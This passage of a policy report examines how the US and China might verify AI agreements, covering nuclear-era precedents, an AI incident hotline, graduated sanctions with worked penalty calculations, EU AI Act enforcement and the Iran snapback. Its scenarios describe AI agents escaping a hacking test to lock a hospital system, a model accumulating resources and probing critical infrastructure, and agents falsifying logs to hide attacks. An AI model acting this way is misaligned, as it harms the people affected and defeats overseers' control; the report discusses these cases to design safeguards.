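The ratings are Krawec's own judgments, but they fit Coe and Vaynman's argument because the easiest tool needs no access and the hardest would expose much more of a country's computing capacity.

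A more serious limit of the nuclear comparison is that the IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, and the United States and China already have such weapons. The two countries choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, so their acceptance of the IAEA is little evidence that they would open military data centres to each other.

The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully, and the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban supports peaceful chemistry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly proposes sharing safe AI applications as an incentive to join. The offer might attract countries without strong AI industries. It would appeal less to China, which has its own models and would mainly want the chips it can't buy under American export controls.

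### Trials before a treaty

Daley takes the history of nuclear test monitoring as evidence that rivals can develop and test monitoring methods together before they reach political agreement. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial or parallel national exercises.

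*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites another precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which gave both sides experience with equipment on a rival's territory. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such tests, but it came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on stronger verification. Because the treaty already existed, the experiment is better evidence that trials can rescue a stalled agreement than that they can create a new one.

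Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from past cooperation to AI in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US–Chinese paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They find both possibilities and limits in cooperation on verification, but see it as most valuable for risks that cross borders, where each country could make commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping its own. They propose turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then checking them with a combination of oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

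The goal "AI agents must not attack foreign power grids" is too broad to check directly. A narrower claim might be that a named data centre runs only models that have passed an agreed test for refusing such attacks. Auditors could review the test (oversight), re-running recorded computations could show which model was in use (proof), and devices in the building could show whether the records were complete (infrastructure). Comparing the results, much as the IAEA compares different kinds of information, might reveal a failure in one approach.

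Shih and colleagues do not present this as a system ready for use. Some mechanisms are more mature than others, and practical arrangements acceptable to both countries would need more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. They also want both sides to be able to trust how the tools are researched and developed, because more capable AI may require more ambitious controls. The twelve authors do not commit either government, but their collaboration shows that Chinese and American researchers can discuss verification in detail while official talks remain vague. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that research cooperation has intensified more widely, although the governments do not coordinate regulation, standards or enforcement.

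Official talks are likely to start with less sensitive matters. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited sharing of information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control, with less sensitive subjects left to unofficial meetings. IFP, an American think tank, wants the official dialogue to prepare verification measures as well.

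A first trial could run a published Chinese model on a rack of chips in a third country, so that neither side would have to expose a secret system. Each government could plant dummy secrets in the records and challenge the other to extract them through the monitoring channel. The organisers could also run an unapproved model at random times to see whether the monitors noticed. The trial would measure how often the equipment caught a breach and how much other information it revealed, which a treaty would have to balance.

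## Hotlines between governments

An incident channel is a standing hotline that a government can use to ask a rival about a suspicious sign or warn it about a dangerous AI event. Governments accept hotlines more readily than on-site inspections because each side decides what to reveal, but this also limits how much the messages can prove.

### Accidents that look like attacks

An incident channel can help when an accident looks like an attack. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) imagines an American drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The United States might want to tell the Chinese military immediately that the drone's actions were unintended. Ruhl wants the line to cover civilian systems too. In his other example, China learns that an advanced model in a third country has begun accumulating resources on stock markets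 and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China and the United States might then have only minutes to work together.

A government that notices a suspicious sign may also have nobody to ask about it. Embassy staff can pass on a question about an undeclared cluster or a stream of hostile traffic, but they may not know which office could answer it. Officials then have to choose between ignoring the sign and responding to a breach that may not have happened.

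A government should give less weight to a warning that an attacker would also be likely to send. Suppose it finds a foreign AI agent in its networks and considers an accident and an attack equally likely. If the other government would send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents and a false one during 20% of attacks, a warning raises the chance that this was an accident from 50% to 80%. If a warning were equally likely in either case, the chance would stay at 50%.

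With the same figures, silence from the other government cuts the chance of an accident to 20%. But silence is weaker evidence against an accident if that government may not know about it. If companies notice only half of their accidents in time, warnings follow 40% of accidents, and silence leaves the chance of an accident at about 43%. Late detection is a realistic worry, since OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

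A hotline can't prove compliance, because the sender chooses what to disclose and an honest account of one incident doesn't rule out others. A message is more useful if the recipient can check part of it. For example, a government that falsely claims to have stopped an agent at a certain time risks being caught, because the victim can see whether the agent's traffic continued.

### The parts of an incident channel

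The parties have six matters to settle before the first emergency. The rules in the last column are illustrations:

| Part | Question to settle | Possible rule for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Which events require a message? | An AI agent enters a network in the other country without permission and disrupts a vital service |
| **Sender** | Who may send one? | A duty centre in each capital, open day and night |
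| **Authentication** | How does the recipient know that it is genuine? | An encrypted link, with keys exchanged in advance |
| **Content** | What must it contain? | Times, network addresses, affected systems, steps taken and what is still unknown |
| **Reply** | How soon must the other side answer? | An acknowledgement within 15 minutes and a first answer within four hours |
| **Follow-up** | What may either side ask next? | Whether the agent has stopped, whether copies are running and what else it entered |

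The trigger should create a duty to warn and a right to ask, since the country an agent came from may be the last to notice it. Choosing who sends the message means trading speed against authority. A duty officer can write within minutes but can't make the commitments a president could, and a president may not be immediately available. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach both leaders.

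Authentication matters more now that software can imitate an official's voice or face. Someone who forged a message admitting to an accident might persuade the victim to relax its defences during a real attack. An honest government could also pass on false information if its logs had been falsified. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity this way, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. A good message therefore separates what the sender has confirmed from what it has only read in a log.

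A reply deadline works best if the first reply confirms receipt without admitting anything. Officials who know that this reply has no political meaning can send it before their superiors have agreed on a position. The agreed list of follow-up questions protects both sides, because a question about how a model works might otherwise look like an attempt to steal secrets.

### Lessons from Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow diplomatic messages were. Ruhl quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador at the time, who recalled that the embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and could only pray that he went to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with a girl.

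The 1963 link was a teleprinter, and its written messages gave each side an exact record and time to translate. Each government supplied keys for the encryption through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its best ciphers. Operators tested the line every hour. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used the link to explain to Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area, so that the Soviet government would not misread the movement.

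Governments with a hotline still have to agree on what to report over it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear weapons in the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. Each side promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that could create a risk of nuclear war, and to announce certain missile launches in advance. Either side could also ask for information about other unexplained nuclear incidents. An AI agreement could include a similar duty to notify and right to ask.

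The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how US and Soviet ships behaved at close quarters, such as a ban on simulated attacks on each other, but did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail. It also required the navies to exchange information about collisions through their attachés. Naval officers from both sides met each year to review incidents, which let them deal with minor ones without involving their countries' leaders.

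Ruhl notes that the US National Security Commission on AI proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for US–China relations. The comparison fits drones and robot ships better than software agents, which lack a warship's flag and captain and may pass through servers in several countries before anyone knows where they came from.

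In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which show the value of using a channel routinely. Staff in Washington and Moscow worked around the clock, exchanging notices about missile launches and arms-control matters in fixed formats. The constant traffic kept them in practice and would have quickly revealed a broken link. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well. Washington used this channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia denied any interference, so a complaint can go unacknowledged even when the channel works well.

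### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a direct telephone link between their defence departments since 2008. The main problem with these lines has been unanswered calls.

In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, American officials could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. A likely explanation is that Chinese leaders were still working out what had happened and no lower-ranking official had permission to speak. A duty officer with standing authority to acknowledge a call and pass on basic facts could have helped.

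China's silence in February 2023 was more deliberate. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, saying that the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. Better equipment or more staff would not have changed that decision. Governments could treat acknowledging a call as separate from holding a political conversation, so that answering is less of a concession. They could also agree in advance what happens if nobody answers, though a government could still stay silent to show its anger.

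Some hotline calls have gone through. Ruhl cites reports that in 2020 General Mark Milley used the defence link to assure his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning a surprise attack. American officials had learned that China's military was seriously worried about one. Ruhl admits that such cases can't show how effective hotlines are, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the hotline.

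The military contacts were active again in late 2026. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers held their annual maritime safety meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). An AI channel could use people and procedures from both, though neither is an obvious place to report an accident at a private AI company.

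### The AI channel agreed in September

The AI channel began as an American proposal. After talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism", which he meant for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda of the AI discussions. This separation may help the channel survive, since a warning system tied to chip access could break down in the next trade dispute.

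Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, committing them to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls these "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council calls them "AI incidents", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House claim that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The difference is harmless as long as "SI" means all AI. If officials later used it only for the most powerful systems, the two governments could disagree about whether an incident with a weaker agent counted.

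The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident with an AI-controlled drone could fall under both arrangements. The published statements don't explain which line to use, so in an emergency each side might wait for a call on a different line.

Bessent has mentioned possible protocols that the dialogue could add. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, they would cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In the same report, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

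In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel was already agreed and would let each government warn the other directly about a serious incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, does not quote him as saying it was working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

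The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added little. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its summary of the summit, and that Washington had not yet published its own. Trump told reporters that he and Xi thought minimal safeguards would be positive. Asked what these would involve, he said the two had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent's announcement the next day concerned human control of military decisions, not the hotline.

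By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was operating or confirmed that the dialogue planned for November had taken place. They have publicly agreed that the channel should exist and that it is for "incidents", which Bessent narrows to serious ones affecting national security. They have not published a rule on any of the six parts, though they may have made progress in private.

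Trump and Xi have another chance to settle some of this at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where officials expect them to meet. Relations have become more strained since Shenzhen. On 30 November three US departments warned American companies that recent Chinese decrees had made China a riskier place to do business, as The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026) reports. The trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). If the truce collapsed, the channel could face a test like that of 2023 before anyone had used it.

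### A standing dialogue or a threshold

Proposals for developing the channel differ on where to begin. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would start with regular meetings. They model these on the maritime consultation that met in Shanghai, which they take as evidence that the two countries can keep talking if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some benefit. The dialogue would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, with the subgroups introduced in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

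Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. A hotline meant to work within hours would also need faster domestic reporting than New York's 72-hour deadline requires.

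Experts also disagree about how high the threshold should be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. If the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal had entered a Chinese one, it would have met Triolo's trigger but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would produce more warnings, including many about trivial events, while a high one could mean that a government sends no warning until somebody is hurt. The governments could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging routine notices about unauthorised access and urgent messages reserved for serious harm.

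Sisson divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. A duty to notify fits the first group much better, because a government that ordered an attack is unlikely to report it. For attacks, the right to ask is more useful, especially when criminals are responsible and the government whose territory they used is willing to help.

Ruhl goes further than either threshold, suggesting that an AI version of the 1971 agreement could require advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Such notices could prevent some false alarms, but they would also help a rival track the pace of secret work. Trump might well object. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

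Governments need both a standing dialogue and a threshold for reporting incidents. Officials who meet twice a year can't respond to an attack in progress, and a threshold will soon be out of date if nobody reviews it. If time is short, a provisional threshold looks like the better start. The two governments could agree within weeks to report any AI agent that disrupts a hospital or power grid in the other country, then spend a year working out definitions through the dialogue.

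Chris McGuire suggested at a Council on Foreign Relations event that September's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both countries have reasons to keep their weaknesses private. McGuire still thinks talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

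A harsher criticism, supported by the record of unanswered calls, is that China may ignore the AI line when it matters most. Ruhl instead sees that record as a reason to put more effort into building a habit of using hotlines, as Washington and Moscow did. There have been too few crises to prove either view. Triolo expects a channel to remain useful in tense periods, but thinks its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A hotline costs little compared with the inspections in earlier proposals, so the sceptics' objections are a better reason not to rely on one than not to build one.

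### A hospital network, hour by hour

Chan gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose that an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes from the test and enters the network of a hospital in western China. It is 9 p.m. on a Friday in Washington and 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. While searching for passwords, the agent locks the hospital's laboratory system, and doctors start sending emergency patients elsewhere. The times below are invented, and they compare a case with no preparation to one in which the two governments have agreed on a threshold, contacts and technical staff:

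| Hours after entry | Nothing settled beforehand | Threshold, contacts and staff settled |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | The hospital reports an intrusion | The hospital reports an intrusion |
| **4** | Chinese officials debate how serious it is | Beijing sends a standard notice, and Washington acknowledges it within 15 minutes |
| **5** | Investigators trace the traffic to rented American servers | Washington sends the times and addresses to AI developers and cloud companies |
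| **7** | Officials debate whether to tell the United States | The company finds a match in its logs and stops the agent |
| **8** | The debate continues | Washington explains the failed test and lists the other networks the agent entered |
| **9** | Beijing calls the American embassy | Chinese staff confirm that the traffic has stopped and ask about remaining copies |
| **17** | The message reaches an American official who can act | The hospital's laboratory is working again |
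| **20** | Chinese security officials propose disabling the American servers | Technical staff continue to exchange details |
| **28** | The company finds the agent and stops it | Both sides begin writing an account for a later review |

Preparation lets the company stop the agent 21 hours sooner. The threshold saves about five hours, because a disrupted hospital clearly qualifies and nobody has to debate whether to send a notice. Known contacts save nearly eight, because the message goes straight to a duty officer who can act on it. Technical staff who know which records to request, and a domestic rule that makes companies search their logs at once, save the remaining eight or so.

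Without preparation, the most dangerous moment comes at hour 20. Chinese officials know that an attack on a hospital came from an American address, but they have no explanation for it. If they disable the servers, they may also cut off other customers, perhaps including an American hospital. American officials who still don't know about the escaped agent could take this for an unprovoked attack and retaliate. In the prepared case, both governments have known the likely cause for 12 hours by then.

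The hospital should still take ordinary defensive steps, such as disconnecting infected machines as soon as it can, without waiting for Washington. The notice should omit patient records and any details of the hospital's security that the American side doesn't need, because it could use them later.

Preparation helps less if the story about the test is false. Suppose an American intelligence agency had sent the agent and arranged for a company to take the blame. The duty officer in Washington might pass on the explanation in good faith. Chinese staff could confirm that the traffic had stopped and compare the company's records with the hospital's, but they might never discover who gave the order. If it happened again, Beijing could compare each new explanation with the earlier ones, and a second or third "failed test" at a Chinese hospital within a year would be much harder to believe.

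## Graduated responses to suspected breaches

An explanation sent over a hotline may be late, incomplete or false. A graduated response gives the government that receives it a series of steps that starts with a question and can end with leaving the agreement. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences, such as closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access.

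### Seven steps

Suppose two states agree to declare every large AI data centre and to run only approved models there. In return, each lets the other's companies rent computing capacity on its territory. One state then spots an undeclared site in the other. Their agreement might provide for these steps:

| Step | Evidence required | Who decides | How it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Question** | One agreed sign, such as a satellite image of the site | Duty staff on either side | A satisfactory answer closes it |
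| **2. Explanation** | A question in the agreed form | The inspected party answers, and technical staff from both sides check the answer | The inspected party can correct it |
| **3. Extra inspection** | No answer, or one that conflicts with other evidence | The monitoring party, within a yearly quota | It ends on a fixed date |
| **4. Public finding** | Two independent kinds of evidence | A joint panel, or each side separately if the panel is split | A published correction |
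| **5. Suspended benefits** | A breach that is very likely, after a chance to reply | The government that grants the benefit | It ends after a set time unless there is a new breach |
| **6. Wider sanctions** | A confirmed breach that is grave or repeated | National leaders, with any allies who join | Leaders lift them in stages as compliance returns |
| **7. Withdrawal** | A breach that defeats the agreement's purpose | The head of government, after a notice period | Cancelling the notice, or a new agreement |

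The more damage a response would do if the suspicion were mistaken, the more evidence it requires. An alarm that leaves the chance of a breach at 27%, as in the earlier example, justifies asking a question but not imposing a sanction. A second independent check raised that chance to 87%, which might justify suspending a benefit.

A good explanation includes something the other side can check. If the owner says the site is a commercial data centre it forgot to declare, it can supply purchase records for the chips and a list of customers. If these fit the other evidence, the owner declares the site and both sides delete the alarm from the record. If the owner refuses an inspection, the case should move up one step rather than straight to sanctions, because a refusal does not prove a breach, just as Iraq's refusals in the 1990s did not prove that it had weapons.

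The first three steps should stay private, because a public accusation makes it harder for the accusing government to admit a mistake and for its rival to admit a breach.

Suspending benefits only works if the agreement provides some. Washington could not threaten to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips if its export controls already prevented this. Suspension also harms the country that imposes it, because its companies lose customers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on harsher measures against states and other actors who pursue superintelligence. These start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and can escalate to disrupting the work.

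Withdrawal comes last because it usually ends the inspections as well as the limits. A notice period of, say, 90 days would give both governments time to reconsider.

None of these steps should delay self-defence, such as blocking an attacking agent's traffic.

### Why the first response should be mild

The best-known evidence for graduated sanctions comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who compared communities that had long managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems with others that had failed. In many of the successful systems, the first penalty for breaking a rule was too small to make cheating unprofitable, she reports in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). This puzzled Ostrom, who had spent 15 years studying the police and knew the economic theory that penalties must outweigh the gains from crime.

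She argues that the first penalty mainly conveys information. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and therefore that others who cheat will probably be caught too. The penalty also shows that the community still trusts the offender, who may have broken the rule by mistake or because of a personal difficulty. Many people in these communities cooperate only as long as most others do, so ignoring the offence could start a general decline in cooperation. The community can impose heavier penalties if the person breaks the rule again.

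Ostrom reports that 24 of 33 later studies moderately or strongly supported her eight design principles, and only one strongly challenged them. These counts reflect each study's overall verdict on the principles, so they are weaker evidence for graduated sanctions alone. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) tested graduated sanctions more directly, in a laboratory experiment where participants shared a resource and punished each other under different rules. Graduated sanctions were more effective than strict ones in the long term. The experiment only partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when the participants choose them.

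Rival governments usually can't observe each other's AI deployment as easily as villagers can see a neighbour's field, and they depend on each other for less. A government may also take a mild response to mean that its rival is afraid to act. But governments have at least as much reason as villagers to allow for honest mistakes, since a company may break an AI limit without its government's knowledge.

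### How large a penalty can be

A penalty has to be large enough to deter a breach, yet small enough that a compliant party can live with the occasional false alarm. Let *G* be the gain from a breach in one period and *b* the benefit that the arrangement brings each party per period. Let *p* now stand for the detection probability, and *q* for the chance of a false alarm in a period without a breach. If every alarm leads to a penalty *L*, a party that complies can expect *b* − *qL* per period, while one that cheats can expect *b* + *G* − *pL*. Complying is the better choice if

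*L* > *G* / (*p* − *q*).

A compliant party will stay in the arrangement only if its expected benefit is positive, which requires

*L* < *b* / *q*.

Suppose that a party gains 4 (*b*) from taking part in the agreement and complying, and an extra 10 (*G*) if it breaches. The chance of an alarm is 25% (*p*) if it breaches and 5% (*q*) if it complies. The penalty for an alarm must then be above 50 to deter a breach and below 80 to keep a compliant party in the agreement. If the false alarm rate rises to 10%, the penalty must be above 67 and below 40, so no penalty meets both conditions. In general, a workable penalty exists only if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + *G*/*b*. With these gains, a breach must be more than 3.5 times as likely as compliance to cause an alarm.

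An inquiry before the penalty can restore this ratio. Suppose the inquiry confirms 80% of real breaches but also wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms. With 10% false alarms, the chance of a penalty becomes 20% for a cheat and 2% for a compliant party:

| | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty a compliant party accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **5% false alarms, penalty after every alarm** | 50 | 80 |
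| **10% false alarms, penalty after every alarm** | 67 | 40 |
| **10% false alarms, penalty only after an inquiry** | 56 | 200 |

The inquiry misses some real breaches, so the smallest useful penalty is slightly higher than it was with 5% false alarms. More importantly, an innocent party is now much less likely to be penalized. Even if each inquiry cost the inspected party 5, penalties between about 51 and 175 would still work.

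A less ambitious limit can also help. If it reduced the gain from a breach to 4 and the benefit of the arrangement to 3, a penalty between 27 and 30 would work even with 10% false alarms and no inquiry. But that range is narrow, and governments can only guess most of these quantities.

### Punishments that end

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how cooperation can survive when nobody can tell cheating from bad luck. It models a cartel whose members agree to keep the price high by producing less. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak.

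The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the competitive level for a fixed time, then return to the agreement. In the model, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. They carry out the punishment anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't. So occasional breakdowns are part of how the cartel works and don't show that it has failed.

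A suspension of benefits can work in the same way. Suppose that each alarm suspends the arrangement for *n* periods, during which neither party gains anything from it. With no discount on future benefits, Green and Porter's formula gives a compliant party an average benefit of *b*/(1 + *nq*) per period. One suspension therefore costs it

*nb* / (1 + *nq*),

and this has to reach the minimum penalty from the previous calculation. In the example with 5% false alarms, the suspension must last 34 periods. If a period is a month, that is almost three years, and even two perfectly honest parties would spend 63% of their time in suspension. With the same inquiry as before, 16 months would be enough, and honest parties would spend about 14% of their time in suspension. With 10% false alarms and no inquiry, even a permanent suspension would be too weak to deter.

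Green and Porter's model assumes conditions that an AI agreement might not meet. The firms must all see the same signal, or they will not know when the punishment begins and ends. If a government suspended benefits because of secret intelligence, it would look to its rival as if it were breaking the agreement. The model also assumes a stable industry, but AI may change greatly during a 16-month suspension.

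Later theory casts some doubt on mild penalties. David Pearce, quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), argued in 1992 that punishing more often but less severely generally loses efficiency, because the weaker signals that trigger the punishment are worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In the model he describes, it is best either to continue full cooperation or to start the harshest sustainable punishment. Unlike the players in such models, states can investigate a signal before they respond, but his argument is still a good reason to avoid imposing small sanctions on thin evidence. The early steps of the seven above gather evidence, and deliberate penalties start later.

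People may also find it hard to resume cooperation. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, an experimental study, found some support for Green and Porter's theory, but the participants' behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones. An agreement should therefore set an end date for each suspension in advance, so that resuming cooperation doesn't depend on officials' willingness to forgive.

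### European enforcement against AI companies

The European Union's AI Act already applies a graduated response to AI developers. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

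The AI Office began by formally requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office sent one set of requests, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

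Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model. The Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. Information from these channels could help it check the answers.

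By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a formal evaluation, a market restriction or a fine against a model provider under these powers. An official had promised a "constructive dialogue" with companies, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Researchers and civil-society groups wanted firmer action and argued in a letter that the credibility of the rules depends on using penalties when appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which signed the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

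Four months of questions is a reasonable start for a graduated system, but the stronger powers are still untested. Using them against American companies could be politically damaging. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

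The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, combined several rounds of talks with one very large penalty. It lifted United Nations sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. A party with a complaint could take it to a Joint Commission of the deal's members, which had to meet within a week, or within three days if the matter was urgent, according to the rules published by the EEAS in *Joint Commission*. (The EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

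The commission had 15 days to settle the complaint. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then had another 15 days. The board had one member from each side and an independent third, and its opinion was not binding. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) explains that the commission then had five days to reconsider, after which a dissatisfied party could stop performing its own commitments. Without extensions, the process took 35 days.

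The final stage, known as "snapback", took place at the UN Security Council, where Russia and China could normally have protected Iran with their vetoes. To prevent this, the deal's negotiators had the Council vote on whether to continue the relief from sanctions rather than whether to reimpose them. Under Resolution 2231, a complaint of "significant non-performance" gave the Council 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, all the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions returned automatically. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the relief. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting that the parties had resolved the issue.

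Britain, France and Germany started the complaint procedure on 14 January 2020. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that the parties extended the first round of talks nine days later, then indefinitely on 4 February. The three countries did not trigger snapback until August 2025. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*.

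The long delay shows a weakness of having only one large penalty, with little between talks and full sanctions. Restoring every sanction would have been a drastic answer to Iran's early breaches, and Iran had warned that it would then stop keeping its commitments. The Europeans may also have had other reasons to wait. The United States had left the deal in 2018, so Iran was already receiving less than it had been promised, and further pressure might have ended any chance of reviving the deal.

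Snapback restored the sanctions despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but both countries then refused to recognise them. They argue that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. A year after snapback, the committee overseeing the sanctions had not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Diplomats told The National, for *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), that China and Russia had rejected all eight candidates for the committee's panel of experts. On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member.

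The negotiators protected the decision to restore sanctions from a veto, but not the bodies that monitor those sanctions. Restored sanctions are also difficult to lift, because any permanent member can veto the new resolution required.

Snapback did not bring Iran back into compliance either. In September 2026 the IAEA's governing board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations. But NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* reports that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the Europeans triggered snapback. Nobody can separate the effect of the sanctions from that of both this bombing and the longer war that followed in 2026.

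The two systems differ in most respects:

| | EU AI Act | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Companies | A state |
| **Steps** | Questions, evaluation, corrective measures, market restrictions and fines | Talks, then all earlier UN sanctions at once |
| **Who can start it** | The Commission's AI Office | Any state taking part in the deal |
| **Main weakness** | The stronger steps are untested | No intermediate penalty, and disputed enforcement |
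| **Use by early December 2026** | Requests for information | Used in full once, in 2025 |

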